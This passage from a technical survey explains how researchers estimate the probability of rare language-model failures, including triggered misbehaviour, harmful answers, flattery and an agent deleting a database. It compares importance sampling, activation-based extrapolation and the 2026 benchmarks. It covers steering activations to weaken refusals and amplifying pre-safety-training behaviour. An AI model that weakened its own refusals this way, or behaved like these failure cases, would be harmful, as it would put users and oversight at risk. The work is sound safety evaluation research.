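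Statisticians knew of the problem long before language models. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, says that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. (For token strings of a fixed length, the variance is finite if q gives every failing input a nonzero probability, but it can still be enormous.) Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, found cases where proposals derived from a standard theory of rare events gave estimators whose variance grew as the event became rarer. In all their examples, the event could happen in more than one way, and they fixed the estimators by giving explicit weight to the less likely ways that the theory had neglected. This works when those ways are known, but we seldom know the ways a language model can go wrong.

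*Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) recommends mixing the original distribution into the proposal, which is a partial safeguard. If half the samples come from p, then q(x) is always at least p(x)/2, so no weight can exceed 2. This limit rules out the largest overestimates and helps in calculating an upper confidence limit, but it does not help find the missing failures. In the example, the second kind would still appear in only one sample in a million, so 10,000 samples would miss it 99% of the time.

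In the worst case, the proposal misses every kind of failure and the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu note that this often happens with the rarest target tokens. Better samplers may help. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes ITGIS and MHIS as relatively simple and says that more advanced methods might have beaten them. But a sampler must reach a failing input before it can weight it, so for the hash-triggered model described earlier, any sampler that is feasible to run would almost certainly return zero.

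## Can a model's activations reveal a risk when no failing input is found?

Sometimes they can, at least in principle. A rare failure may need several conditions to coincide, each common enough to observe on its own. For example, the model described earlier misbehaves only when a document passes three independent checks, each of which one document in a thousand passes. Hilton imagines that a separate neuron carries out each check. Across a million test documents, each neuron would fire about 1,000 times, even if no document made all three fire at once. A tester who could see from the network that the three together cause the failure could multiply their frequencies to estimate its probability at one in a billion, without knowing what sort of document would set off all three.

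Activation extrapolation applies this idea to a trained network. The tester runs the model on random inputs, fits a distribution to the activations or logits, and calculates how much of that distribution lies where the model would fail. Wu and Hilton call this approach non-constructive because it yields a probability without producing a failing input. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) describes it as a hybrid because it calculates the final probability from a distribution fitted to samples.

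Unlike importance sampling, the activation methods also don't require the tester to know how probable each input was. The Alignment Research Center notes that its two methods could therefore run unchanged on inputs whose tokens depend on one another, as they do in real prompts. But the estimate depends on the shape of the distribution in a region where the tester has no data.

### Fitting a bell curve to the logit gap

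The simplest method, Gaussian Logit Difference, reduces each run of the model to one number. It subtracts the highest logit from the logit of the target token t:

Δ = M_t(x) − max_i M_i(x).

This gap is zero when t ranks first and negative otherwise. The tester computes the mean and standard deviation of Δ over many inputs, assumes that Δ follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and calculates the probability that Δ is zero or more.

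Suppose the mean is −10 and the standard deviation is 2. Zero is then five standard deviations above the mean, and a Gaussian gives a probability of about one in 3.5 million. But the result depends heavily on the assumed curve. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, so extreme values are more common. With the same mean and standard deviation, it gives about one in 1,500.

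In practice, Wu and Hilton replaced the Gaussian probability with a similar formula,

exp(−(c₁μ/(σ + c₂))² + c₃) + c₄,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gap. They chose the four constants to match the true probabilities of the target tokens as well as possible. Even with this help, the method did badly.

Hilton recounts that the team had tried to model the logits as Gaussian, but a curve fitted to the bulk of the data did not fit the tails. The Gaussian model was useful because it let them split the logits into two independent parts. Their next method kept this split without assuming the logits were Gaussian.

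### Recombining the parts of activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each activation into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. For example, suppose there are four samples and the model fails when the two parts, a and b, sum to more than 10.

| Sample | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

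None of the four samples fails, so naive sampling gives an estimate of zero. Pairing each a with each b gives 16 combinations. One of them, a = 5 from the fourth sample with b = 6 from the first, adds up to 11, so the QLD estimate is 1/16.

With real activations, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the final activation v for each. In the models that Wu and Hilton tested, this is a list of 512 numbers from which the last step of arithmetic produces the logits.
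2. "Whiten" the activations by computing u = A⁻¹(v − μ), where μ is their mean and AAᵀ is their covariance matrix. Every coordinate of u then has a variance of 1, and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Choose a direction d in the whitened space. Let a be the part of u that lies along d, and let b be everything else.
4. Count how many of the n² sums a⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ʲ⁾ would make t the top token, and divide by n².

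With 65,536 samples, there are about 4.3 billion pairs, but the program doesn't have to check each one. For any given b, the values of a that make t win form a single interval, because t wins when a satisfies one linear inequality for each rival token. The program sorts the values of a once and then looks up how many fall within each interval.

The direction d matters because both parts need to contribute to the failure. If failure depended on a alone, any value of a high enough to cause a failure would already have caused one in its own sample, and recombining would add nothing. Wu and Hilton chose the direction of the shortest whitened activation that makes the model output t. If whitened activations followed a Gaussian, shorter ones would be more likely, so this activation would be the most likely way for the model to fail.

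A tester could split activations into more than two parts. Wu notes that k parts turn n samples into nᵏ combinations, which would suit a failure that needs three or more unusual conditions. This would take more computation, because the sorting shortcut relies on having only two parts, one of them one-dimensional. Wu also tried modelling one of the two parts as a Gaussian, which can give a positive estimate even when no recombined pair comes close to failing, but this did worse than ordinary QLD.

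### When the parts depend on each other

QLD assumes that a and b are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Suppose a = 5 and b = 6 each occur on one input in 10,000, and the model fails only when they occur together. With enough samples, QLD will estimate the probability of failure at about one in 100 million.

If the inputs that produce a = 5 never produce b = 6, the true probability is zero and the estimate is too high. If one in a hundred of those inputs produces b = 6, the true probability is one in a million and the estimate is 100 times too low. We can't tell from these samples which is true, because even at one in a million, there is a 94% chance that 65,536 samples will include no failures.

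Whitening removes only correlation, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Suppose the same odd inputs make both parts extreme, but each part is equally likely to be extremely high or extremely low, whichever direction the other takes. The positive and negative cases cancel, so the correlation is zero, but the parts are extreme together far more often than if they were independent. (The four-sample example skips whitening. Its a tends to be high when b is low, with a covariance of −2.5, whereas whitened parts would have a covariance of zero.)

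More samples do not fix this, because they only bring the estimate closer to what the probability would be if the parts were independent. Parulekar and Liu found that the estimates in their tests were mostly too high, which they attribute to outliers and heavy tails that remain after whitening. The method does not guarantee that its errors will be overestimates.

### Climbing towards failure in activation space

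In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu introduced Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). It takes the splitting technique that Webb and colleagues had used on the inputs of image classifiers and applies it to the final activations of a language model. The score, s, is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the model outputs the target when s reaches zero. The method sets a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂, and so on up to zero, and multiplies conditional probabilities:

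Pr(s ≥ 0) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the previous threshold).

The program starts with 2,000 whitened activations from ordinary inputs. It sets the first threshold so that about 40% of them pass, discards the others, and copies survivors until there are 2,000 again. It then tries 900 small random steps on each copy, rejecting any that would put it below the threshold. This spreads the copies out over the region above the threshold. The next round uses a higher threshold. Since 0.4²³ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, around 23 rounds are enough to reach a one-in-a-billion event.

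To define which activations are likely, Parulekar and Liu fit a distribution in which each whitened coordinate independently follows a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. A gradient pushes each random step towards activations that are typical under this distribution. The result is the probability of failure under the fitted distribution, which matches the model's real failure probability only if the fit is good in the tails.

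Parulekar and Liu tested how much the choice of distribution matters by estimating a two-layer model's probabilities of outputting 12 target tokens on strings of hexadecimal characters. With a Gaussian, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. A Student-t distribution has heavier tails, and fewer degrees of freedom make them heavier still. With ten degrees of freedom, the number of estimates that low fell to six. It fell to one with five, their usual setting, and to zero with three.

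Like QLD, the method relies on an independence assumption, but a different one. It assumes that an extreme value in one coordinate doesn't make extreme values in the others more likely. When Parulekar and Liu instead used a distribution in which all the coordinates tend to become extreme together, the one remaining bad estimate on hexadecimal strings also improved. They concede that the independence assumption is a limitation.

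Both methods can also count activations that no input could produce. QLD may combine two parts that never occur together, and the random steps of GA-AMLS may reach activations that no string of tokens produces. Latent adversarial training has the same problem. The Alignment Research Center notes that, in a sense, this training also samples from a model of the activations, made up of the observed activations plus Gaussian noise.

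### The first benchmark

Wu and Hilton compared the Gaussian fit and QLD with their two importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, on their one-, two- and four-layer models and eight input distributions. The input strings were 21 to 34 tokens long. The distributions included hexadecimal characters, English words, Python code tokens ending in a colon, fragments of Spanish, and capital letters after the words "She screamed".

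Wu and Hilton randomly picked 256 target tokens for each model and distribution from those with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. (On the two larger models, hexadecimal strings had fewer than 256 such tokens.) Each estimation method could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, too few for naive sampling to see most of the targets. From these calls, QLD could form (2¹⁶)² = 2³² synthetic activations, as many as the real activations used to measure the true probabilities by brute force. Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four of the distributions and ran them on the other four only after settling the details.

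Importance sampling came first, QLD second and the Gaussian fit last. The Gaussian fit barely beat the best constant guess, which gives every token the same estimate. QLD did best in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. Results varied widely between distributions. For example, MHIS did well on hexadecimal strings and ITGIS did well on Spanish. Wu calls the baselines that activation extrapolation beat quite weak and doesn't consider beating them particularly impressive.

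### Scoring a wrong probability

To rank the methods, Wu and Hilton had to decide how much each error should count. The usual choice, the squared difference between estimate and truth, doesn't work for rare events. An estimate of one in a million is 1,000 times too high if the truth is one in a billion, while an estimate of 1.1 in 100,000 is only 10% too high if the truth is 1 in 100,000. Both have a squared error of about 10⁻¹².

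Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate p̂:

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The Itakura–Saito loss is zero for a correct estimate. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who is unsure of the answer minimizes their expected loss by reporting their best estimate. The loss is far higher for underestimates than for overestimates, which is reasonable when missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. But it is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returns.

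Wu and Hilton dealt with this by replacing each estimate x with c₁x^(c₂) + c₃ before scoring it. They chose the three constants to minimise the loss for each method and input distribution. They scored each token using constants fitted to the other tokens, so that the correct answer for a token could not influence its own adjusted estimate. The constant c₃ turns zeros into small positive numbers, and the other two can largely correct estimates that are consistently, say, 100 times too high.

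Parulekar and Liu object that this correction requires the true probabilities of many rare events, which a tester outside a benchmark wouldn't have. The objection is fair, but the corrected scores still measure how well a method distinguishes likelier tokens from rarer ones. Uncorrected scores measure the accuracy of the estimates themselves, and a tester with one rare failure to assess and nothing to calibrate against needs an accurate estimate.

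Parulekar and Liu's replacement, the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss, adds up a penalty over all the values s between the true probability and the estimate:

loss = p^(α−2) × ∫ (s − p)(s + ε)^(−α) ds, integrated from s = p to s = p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front makes a given relative error count about equally for common and rare events. The exponent α controls how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor give the same loss. Higher values penalize underestimates more, and α = 2 with no shift gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

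| Estimate | Itakura–Saito loss | SPB loss, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 times too high | 5.9 | 59 |
| 1,000 times too low | 992 | 59 |
| Zero | Infinite | About 30 to 3,400 |

The SPB figures for nonzero estimates leave out the shift, ε, which changes them only slightly. The range for an estimate of zero covers true probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ and uses Parulekar and Liu's value of ε. A larger ε would reduce the penalty for estimates of zero, so the choice of ε partly determines how badly importance sampling scores. Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, and their main comparisons between QLD and GA-AMLS held over nearly the whole range.

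### A different winner

Without the fitted correction, the original ranking reversed. Parulekar and Liu reran the benchmark with GA-AMLS added and the Gaussian fit left out. These are the average losses over the eight input distributions, where lower is better:

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | α = 1.5, 2 layers | α = 1.5, 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | α = 2, 2 layers | α = 2, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
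| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

When the loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, GA-AMLS has the lowest loss in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, QLD in four and ITGIS in one. QLD beats both importance sampling methods in 22 of the 24. When the loss penalizes underestimates more, QLD has the lowest loss in all 24, because it tends to overestimate and so mostly avoids the heaviest penalties.

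The new loss only partly explains the change, because Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the published QLD code that affected the search for the shortest failing activation. They report that the fix improved QLD's results. The methods also used different amounts of computing power, with GA-AMLS taking 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target token and three to seven times as long as the importance sampling methods.

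Hexadecimal strings account for most of GA-AMLS's two-layer loss at α = 1.5, where its average is about the same as QLD's. Its loss was 273 on those strings and averaged 19 on the other seven distributions. QLD also did badly on hexadecimal strings at α = 2, with a loss of about 14,600. Overestimates can't explain a loss that high, because even assigning every token a probability of 1 would give a loss of at most 20 per token. Some of QLD's estimates must therefore have been far too low, although it generally overestimates.

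Which method did better also depended on how rare the token was. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS beat QLD on all three models for tokens with probabilities below about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Above that, QLD did better on the two larger models. QLD's overestimates were worst for the rarest tokens. On the one-layer model, its average loss rose from 14 in the most common group to 139 in the rarest. An estimate about 80 times too high would have a loss of 14, and one about 5,000 times too high would have a loss of 139.

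### How accurate are the estimates?

Although a low rank among these methods is bad, a high rank doesn't mean that a method's estimates are accurate. Parulekar and Liu's comparison doesn't include a constant guess as a baseline, but their formula gives the loss one would have had. Every true probability is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so guessing 10⁻⁷ for every token would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100. At α = 1.5, the loss from that guess would be at most 16.2 per token, which is lower than any method's average loss on any of the models.

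At α = 2, always reporting a probability of one in 100,000 would give a loss of at most 8.2 per token. That is close to QLD's average loss on the one-layer model and far below all the other averages.

These guesses have an advantage because they use the known range of the answers. But a tester who didn't know the range, saw no failures in 65,536 runs and cautiously reported one in 65,536 would have done almost as well at α = 2, with a loss of at most 8.6. A few very bad estimates can also dominate the averages and make the methods look worse than they usually are. Wu and Hilton's corrected scores show that QLD does better than a constant after calibration, so its estimates contain information about which tokens are more likely. Without calibration, they can be wrong by factors of hundreds or thousands.

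Running a method again is a poor check on its accuracy, because the estimates can be nearly identical and all be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Parulekar and Liu repeated both activation methods five times on 264 targets. The estimates for any one token barely changed from run to run, but the error varied widely between tokens. Its standard deviation across tokens ranged from a factor of 5 to more than 1,000 for GA-AMLS, and from 4 to about 60 for QLD, depending on the model and input distribution. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the logarithm of the error.

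The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. Every target is a token that the model produced at least a few times in 4.3 billion runs, so the results don't show how often a method would assign a noticeable probability to something the model never does. This matters for detecting a deceptive model, where the tester wants to distinguish a small risk of catastrophe from practically no risk.

### From single tokens to real failures

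All results so far are for models with at most four layers, inputs whose tokens are drawn independently, and failures that consist of a single output token. Token independence is the easiest restriction to relax, since activation extrapolation needs only sample inputs. But nobody has shown that a distribution that roughly fits a small model's activations on random strings would also fit its activations on real prompts, or the activations of a large model.

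Risks in longer outputs are harder to estimate from activations. QLD works because "t has the highest logit" describes a simple region of the final activation space. An agent that deletes a database does so over hundreds of tokens, each with its own activations, and often after reading the results of its earlier actions. No one has identified a region of activation space that corresponds to such a failure. Parulekar and Liu therefore treat their estimates as diagnostic evidence to be combined with tests on real inputs, not as guarantees.

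Both methods are also limited by using only the activations at the very end of the network. When an audience member asked Hilton how QLD counted as looking inside the model at all, he replied that the methods the team hoped to develop would make much more use of the intermediate layers.

In the three-neuron model, suppose the neurons are in the middle of the network, and a later neuron passes on a signal only when all three fire. A document that sets off only one or two of them then leaves no trace in the final activations. QLD would have no parts to recombine, and GA-AMLS would have no basis for predicting activations in the direction of the failure. Both could estimate a negligible probability of failure even though the risk is plainly visible a few layers earlier. Wu tried following the distribution of activations through the network layer by layer, but early versions did badly because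 the real activations were far from Gaussian.

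## How likely is a chatbot to give a harmful answer to one fixed prompt?

Chatbots normally pick tokens at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal on one try may get a harmful answer on another. Angell and colleagues measured how often this happens with 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT, such as help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They put each request, without jailbreaks, to five chat models, once with greedy decoding (temperature 0) and then 10,000 times at temperature 1. A small language model trained as a judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

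| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request can change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples it gave them to more.

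With 10,000 answers to grade per request, rare grading mistakes could produce a result like this. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. This judge seems more accurate than that, because over 82% of the requests never got a flagged answer from Olmo. If its mistakes were spread evenly over Olmo's answers, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000. Unless the judge is much worse at grading Llama's answers, random grading mistakes can't explain most of the 74%.

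"At least once in 10,000" is still not a probability, and getting that result took over three million answers per model. Six methods from 2026 are designed to estimate the probability itself with fewer samples.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to answers instead of prompts. They sample from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. To make this copy, they weaken the model's tendency to refuse by shifting its activations as it writes, a method called activation steering.

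Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but they become less like those the original model would give. Angell and colleagues keep the proposal close to the original model in two ways. One is to mix the two models' probabilities at every token. The other is to use the steered model for only the first few tokens and then switch to the original model. They choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point in a pilot run on 10% of the requests, then use the resulting proposal for all the requests.

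Angell and colleagues found that with 1,000 samples per request, most estimates roughly matched the fractions they counted in 10,000 ordinary samples. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling, and that 500 are enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. They also estimated how often two models would flatter the user or make up facts in reply to innocent but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

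The 10,000-sample counts are a weak check on the smallest of these probabilities. If one of the 10,000 answers is harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison on harmful requests also leaves out every request with no harmful answers in 10,000 samples, where a good estimator would be most useful. For one such request, the method put Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 5 × 10⁻¹², which may be right but is too small to confirm by counting.

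### Why long answers are hard

Since an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the importance weight of an answer y with L tokens is also a product,

w(y) = [p(y₁)/q(y₁)] × [p(y₂ | y₁)/q(y₂ | y₁)] × … × [p(y_L | earlier tokens)/q(y_L | earlier tokens)],

where p is the original model and q the proposal. Small differences at each token can add up to enormous differences between weights.

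Suppose that the proposal always gives a harmful answer, and that every token is a choice between two equally harmful words. Within its harmful answers, the original model picks each word half the time, while the proposal picks them 60% and 40% of the time. This looks like an excellent proposal, but the number of samples needed for 10% accuracy grows exponentially with the length of the answer:

| Tokens in the answer | Samples needed for 10% accuracy |
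|---|---|
| 10 | 50 |
| 100 | 5,800 |
| 500 | 73 billion |

At 500 tokens, a typical answer's weight is less than 1/20,000 of the average. Nearly all of the average comes from answers so rare under the proposal that a sample of practical size won't include them, so the estimate will almost always be far too low.

Only the tokens that the model writes add factors to the weight, so a longer fixed prompt doesn't lengthen the product, as Yang and colleagues point out. Switching back to the original model also helps, because p and q are then equal and every later factor is 1. If the steered model writes 10 tokens of a 500-token answer, only 10 factors can differ from 1. Switching back should work well when the first few words decide whether the model refuses, but probably less well for an agent that goes wrong halfway through a long task.

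Mixing helps less as answers get longer. If the original model makes up 20% of the mixture, no factor can exceed 5, but the product of ten factors can still reach nearly 10 million.

### Training the proposal

Steering can change a model only in fairly simple ways, and tuning it requires some harmful answers. Iterative Unalignment, the method of Yang and colleagues, trains the proposal instead and doesn't need examples of the failure. But it needs a surrogate, a differentiable score that rises as the model gets closer to failing. If the failure is producing a certain word, the surrogate can be the log-probability the model gives that word, averaged over the steps of the answer, which is informative even when the word never appears.

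The method adds a small set of trainable weights to a copy of the model. In each of 300 rounds, the copy writes 128 answers, and training adjusts the added weights to increase the average of

S(y) − λR(y).

S is the surrogate, and R measures how far the copy's token probabilities have moved from the original model's, summed over the tokens in the answer. The program raises λ when the importance weights become too uneven and lowers it when they are more even than necessary. After training, the copy generates new answers for the estimate.

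A surrogate doesn't have to match the failure exactly. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate that rewards only the delete command would waste some samples on agents without the permissions. A surrogate that rewards only one way of deleting data would be worse, because the proposal might undersample the others.

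To test the method, Yang and colleagues needed events whose probabilities they could calculate precisely, so they chose the appearance of a particular target token in the 10, 30 or 50 tokens after a fixed prompt. Estimating the rarest probabilities by counting appearances would take far too many answers, but a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step, whether or not it picks that token. They added up the target's probability at each step until the target appeared or the answer ended. The average of this sum over ordinary answers equals the probability that the target appears. About a million answers gave them reference values for the whole vocabulary, with errors of about 1% for the rarest targets they report.

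The tests on GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, covered ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token answers. To get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 answers on average, compared with 92 million for naive sampling. It took about 37 minutes on one graphics processor, including about 18 minutes to train the proposal, while naive sampling would have taken over 24 days. The saving stayed above 800-fold at all three answer lengths, even for stricter accuracy targets. On the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, tested only with 10-token answers, the method needed about 1,400 answers, compared with 135 million for naive sampling.

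The method saved much less compute for events involving several words. When "the", "was" and "connect" had to appear in that order within 10 tokens, which happens about once in 800,000 answers, it reduced compute by a factor of 35 compared with naive sampling. When three words could come in any order, the reduction was at most a factor of 11. For the most common ordered event, with a probability of 0.26%, training made the method use about 60 times as much compute as naive sampling.

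These events also had unusually good surrogates, because each surrogate directly raised the probability of the words that defined the event. Nobody has an equally direct score for whether an answer helps someone build a weapon. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues used a proposal trained for one word to estimate the probability of events that also involved other words, and the errors grew as the proposal matched the event less closely.

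### Copying promising answers

Weighted Ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues adapted from simulations of molecules, works without a proposal. The original model writes every token, but the program pauses at intervals to copy partial answers that seem to be heading for a failure and drop some of the others.

Suppose the program starts 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 0.001. After a few tokens, 990 of them look harmless and 10 look suspicious. The program resamples so that there are 500 of each kind:

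| Group | Answers before | Answers after | Total weight | Weight of each answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless so far | 990 | 500 | 0.99 | 0.00198 |
| Suspicious | 10 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |

The original model then continues all 1,000 answers independently. At the end, the estimate is the total weight of the answers that fail. Each group keeps its total weight, so the estimate is right on average however the program sorts the answers, though bad sorting makes it less precise.

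Liu and colleagues group early partial answers by the similarity of their activations, because the first few words of an answer often provide little basis for the judge's score. They sort later partial answers by that score. They tested this method on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, with a classifier to flag toxic ones. For one prompt, 13 of about a million ordinary samples were toxic, a rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵.

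With about 14,000 samples per run, the best Weighted Ensemble version averaged 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs, with a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵. Naive sampling would need only about twice as many samples to match that standard deviation. Sorting by the judge's score alone did worse than naive sampling. So did the steered proposals of Angell and colleagues, whose estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, compared with about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ for naive sampling with the same budget. However, naive sampling would have returned zero about 84% of the time, compared with about 3% for the best Weighted Ensemble version and 11% for the steered proposals.

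Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on StrongREJECT requests with harmful-answer rates of 0.25% to 3.8%. With 1,024 samples, their average estimates were 14% to 26% off, compared with 31% to 129% for steered proposals. But these failures are common enough to count with naive sampling. In the two more common categories, individual estimates varied by about 20% of the true rate, no better than the 16% to 19% expected from naive sampling. The method was clearly better only in the rarest category, where its estimates varied by 27%, compared with an expected 62% for naive sampling.

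Weighted Ensemble's samples remain useful if the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made failures over six times as common. One version of Weighted Ensemble was then off by 1%, while the reweighted samples from steered proposals gave an estimate 58% too low. A proposal built for the old definition is unlikely to produce the answers that count as failures only under the new one.

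### Rewriting the ends of answers

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, take a random walk through possible answers, much as MHIS does through possible prompts. Each step cuts the current answer at a random point, writes a new ending, and either accepts the result or goes back to the old answer. In the long run, the walk visits each answer y in proportion to

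p(y) · exp(λs(y)),

where s(y) is a score that guides the walk towards the rare event and λ controls how strongly. They run walks with several values of λ and combine them with a formula from computational chemistry.

p(y) cancels out of the weights because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The weights therefore depend only on the score and on constants that the program estimates from the walks, so they aren't a product of token ratios. Long answers can still be a problem because the walks may never reach the rare answers.

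Dorman and colleagues used an 8-million-parameter story model and estimated how often its stories were very hard to read or had unusually high or low probabilities. These aren't safety failures, and the rarest cases had no independent reference values. Yang and colleagues later tried this method on five of their own token events. Its estimate was 3% too low for an event with probability 6 × 10⁻⁴ and 35% too low for one with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. For the other three, with probabilities from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, there were no hits among 128,000 answers, so it returned zero. Iterative Unalignment's estimates were within 36% for all five events and took slightly less computing time.

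This test may understate how well the method can work. Yang and colleagues used the same untuned range of λ for every event, and the resulting bias was weak. It made the two events that the walks found only about two and six times as common as in ordinary sampling, whereas Iterative Unalignment made them appear in at least 17% of answers. A stronger bias might have reached rarer events. But a tester might not realise that the bias was too weak, because walks that have never found a failure can still pass the standard check for whether they have settled down.

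### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers often have a less safe version of a model, such as one from before safety training. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend the logits of a safe model and a less safe one. They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at several ratios of the two models, then extrapolate to the safe model alone. For example, if the blend complies 10% of the time when the safe model makes up 40% of it, 1% at 60%, and 0.1% at 80%, extrapolating gives 0.01% for the safe model. They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate was roughly linear in the safe model's share when the rate was below 50%. They have no theoretical reason to expect this and warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

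They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with requests it had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to separate the requests it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries from the ones it never would. The method sorted them as well as naive sampling did with up to 30 times as many samples. But sorting is easier than estimating a probability, and a method whose estimates were all 1,000 times too high would get the same score. The method also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the less safe model alone as the proposal, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

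Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the models before and after a round of safety training. Their method takes the change that the training made to the token probabilities and reverses it, going past the earlier model until failures are common. If p_M is the earlier model and p_N the later one, the amplified model is

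log p_α = log p_M + α(log p_M − log p_N) + a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Setting α to −1 gives the later model, 0 gives the earlier one, and positive values exaggerate the difference between them.

To choose α, the method first measures how far the amplified model's answers move away from the earlier model's at a range of settings. This takes no grading. It then grades a single batch of about 1,000 answers at the chosen setting. The fraction that fail gives one point on the line, and the same failures also give its slope:

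slope of log(failure rate) = average, over the failing answers, of the slope of log p_α(answer).

The software can calculate the right-hand side from token probabilities it already has, so there is no need to grade batches at several settings.

In the running example, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model completes a line of code that compares two secret tokens. It fails if it uses an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 completions failed. The safety-trained model is 5.5 steps from that point, so a small error in the slope has a large effect on its estimated failure rate. If the slope were 1.5, the estimate would be about 3 in 100,000, and a slope 10% smaller would more than double it.

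Reichherzer and colleagues compared the method's estimates with direct counts for 41 combinations of model and coding task, with failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. The estimates were within a factor of three of the counts in 37 cases. Importance sampling along the same path was slightly more accurate on single-line completions, where failures took one form, but it needed about four times as many graded answers.

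Whole functions can fail in several ways, and the two approaches made different errors on them. In one task, the amplified batch contained none of the later model's failing programs from the reference count. Importance sampling's estimate for that model was 77 times too low, while extrapolation's was 31% too high. For the earlier model on the same task, the batch covered 90% of the reference failures, and importance sampling was 32% too high while extrapolation was five times too high. A tester without the reference count couldn't tell which of these cases applied. The method reports both estimates, so the tester can at least treat a large gap between them as a warning.

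Extrapolation can also miss failures. Suppose safety training removes one kind of failure but leaves another at a constant rate of one in 10,000 answers. The second kind would be too rare to notice in a batch where 12% of answers fail, and the line extrapolated to the safety-trained model could fall far below one in 10,000.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | Failing examples needed first? | Rarest probability checked | Kind of event | Model size (parameters) | Main source of error |
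|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered proposals (Angell and colleagues) | Weights and activations | Yes, for tuning | About 10⁻⁴, from single failures in 10,000 samples | Harmful, flattering or made-up answers | 1 to 14 billion | Failures the proposal rarely produces |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Weights, for training | No, but needs a surrogate | About 10⁻⁹, from near-exact calculation | Chosen words; a profanity score | 120 million and 2.6 billion | Failures the surrogate neglects |
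| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Activations; a weaker version needs only partial answers and a score | No | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, from 13 failures | Toxic stories; harmful answers | 33 million to 8 billion | Poor sorting of partial answers |
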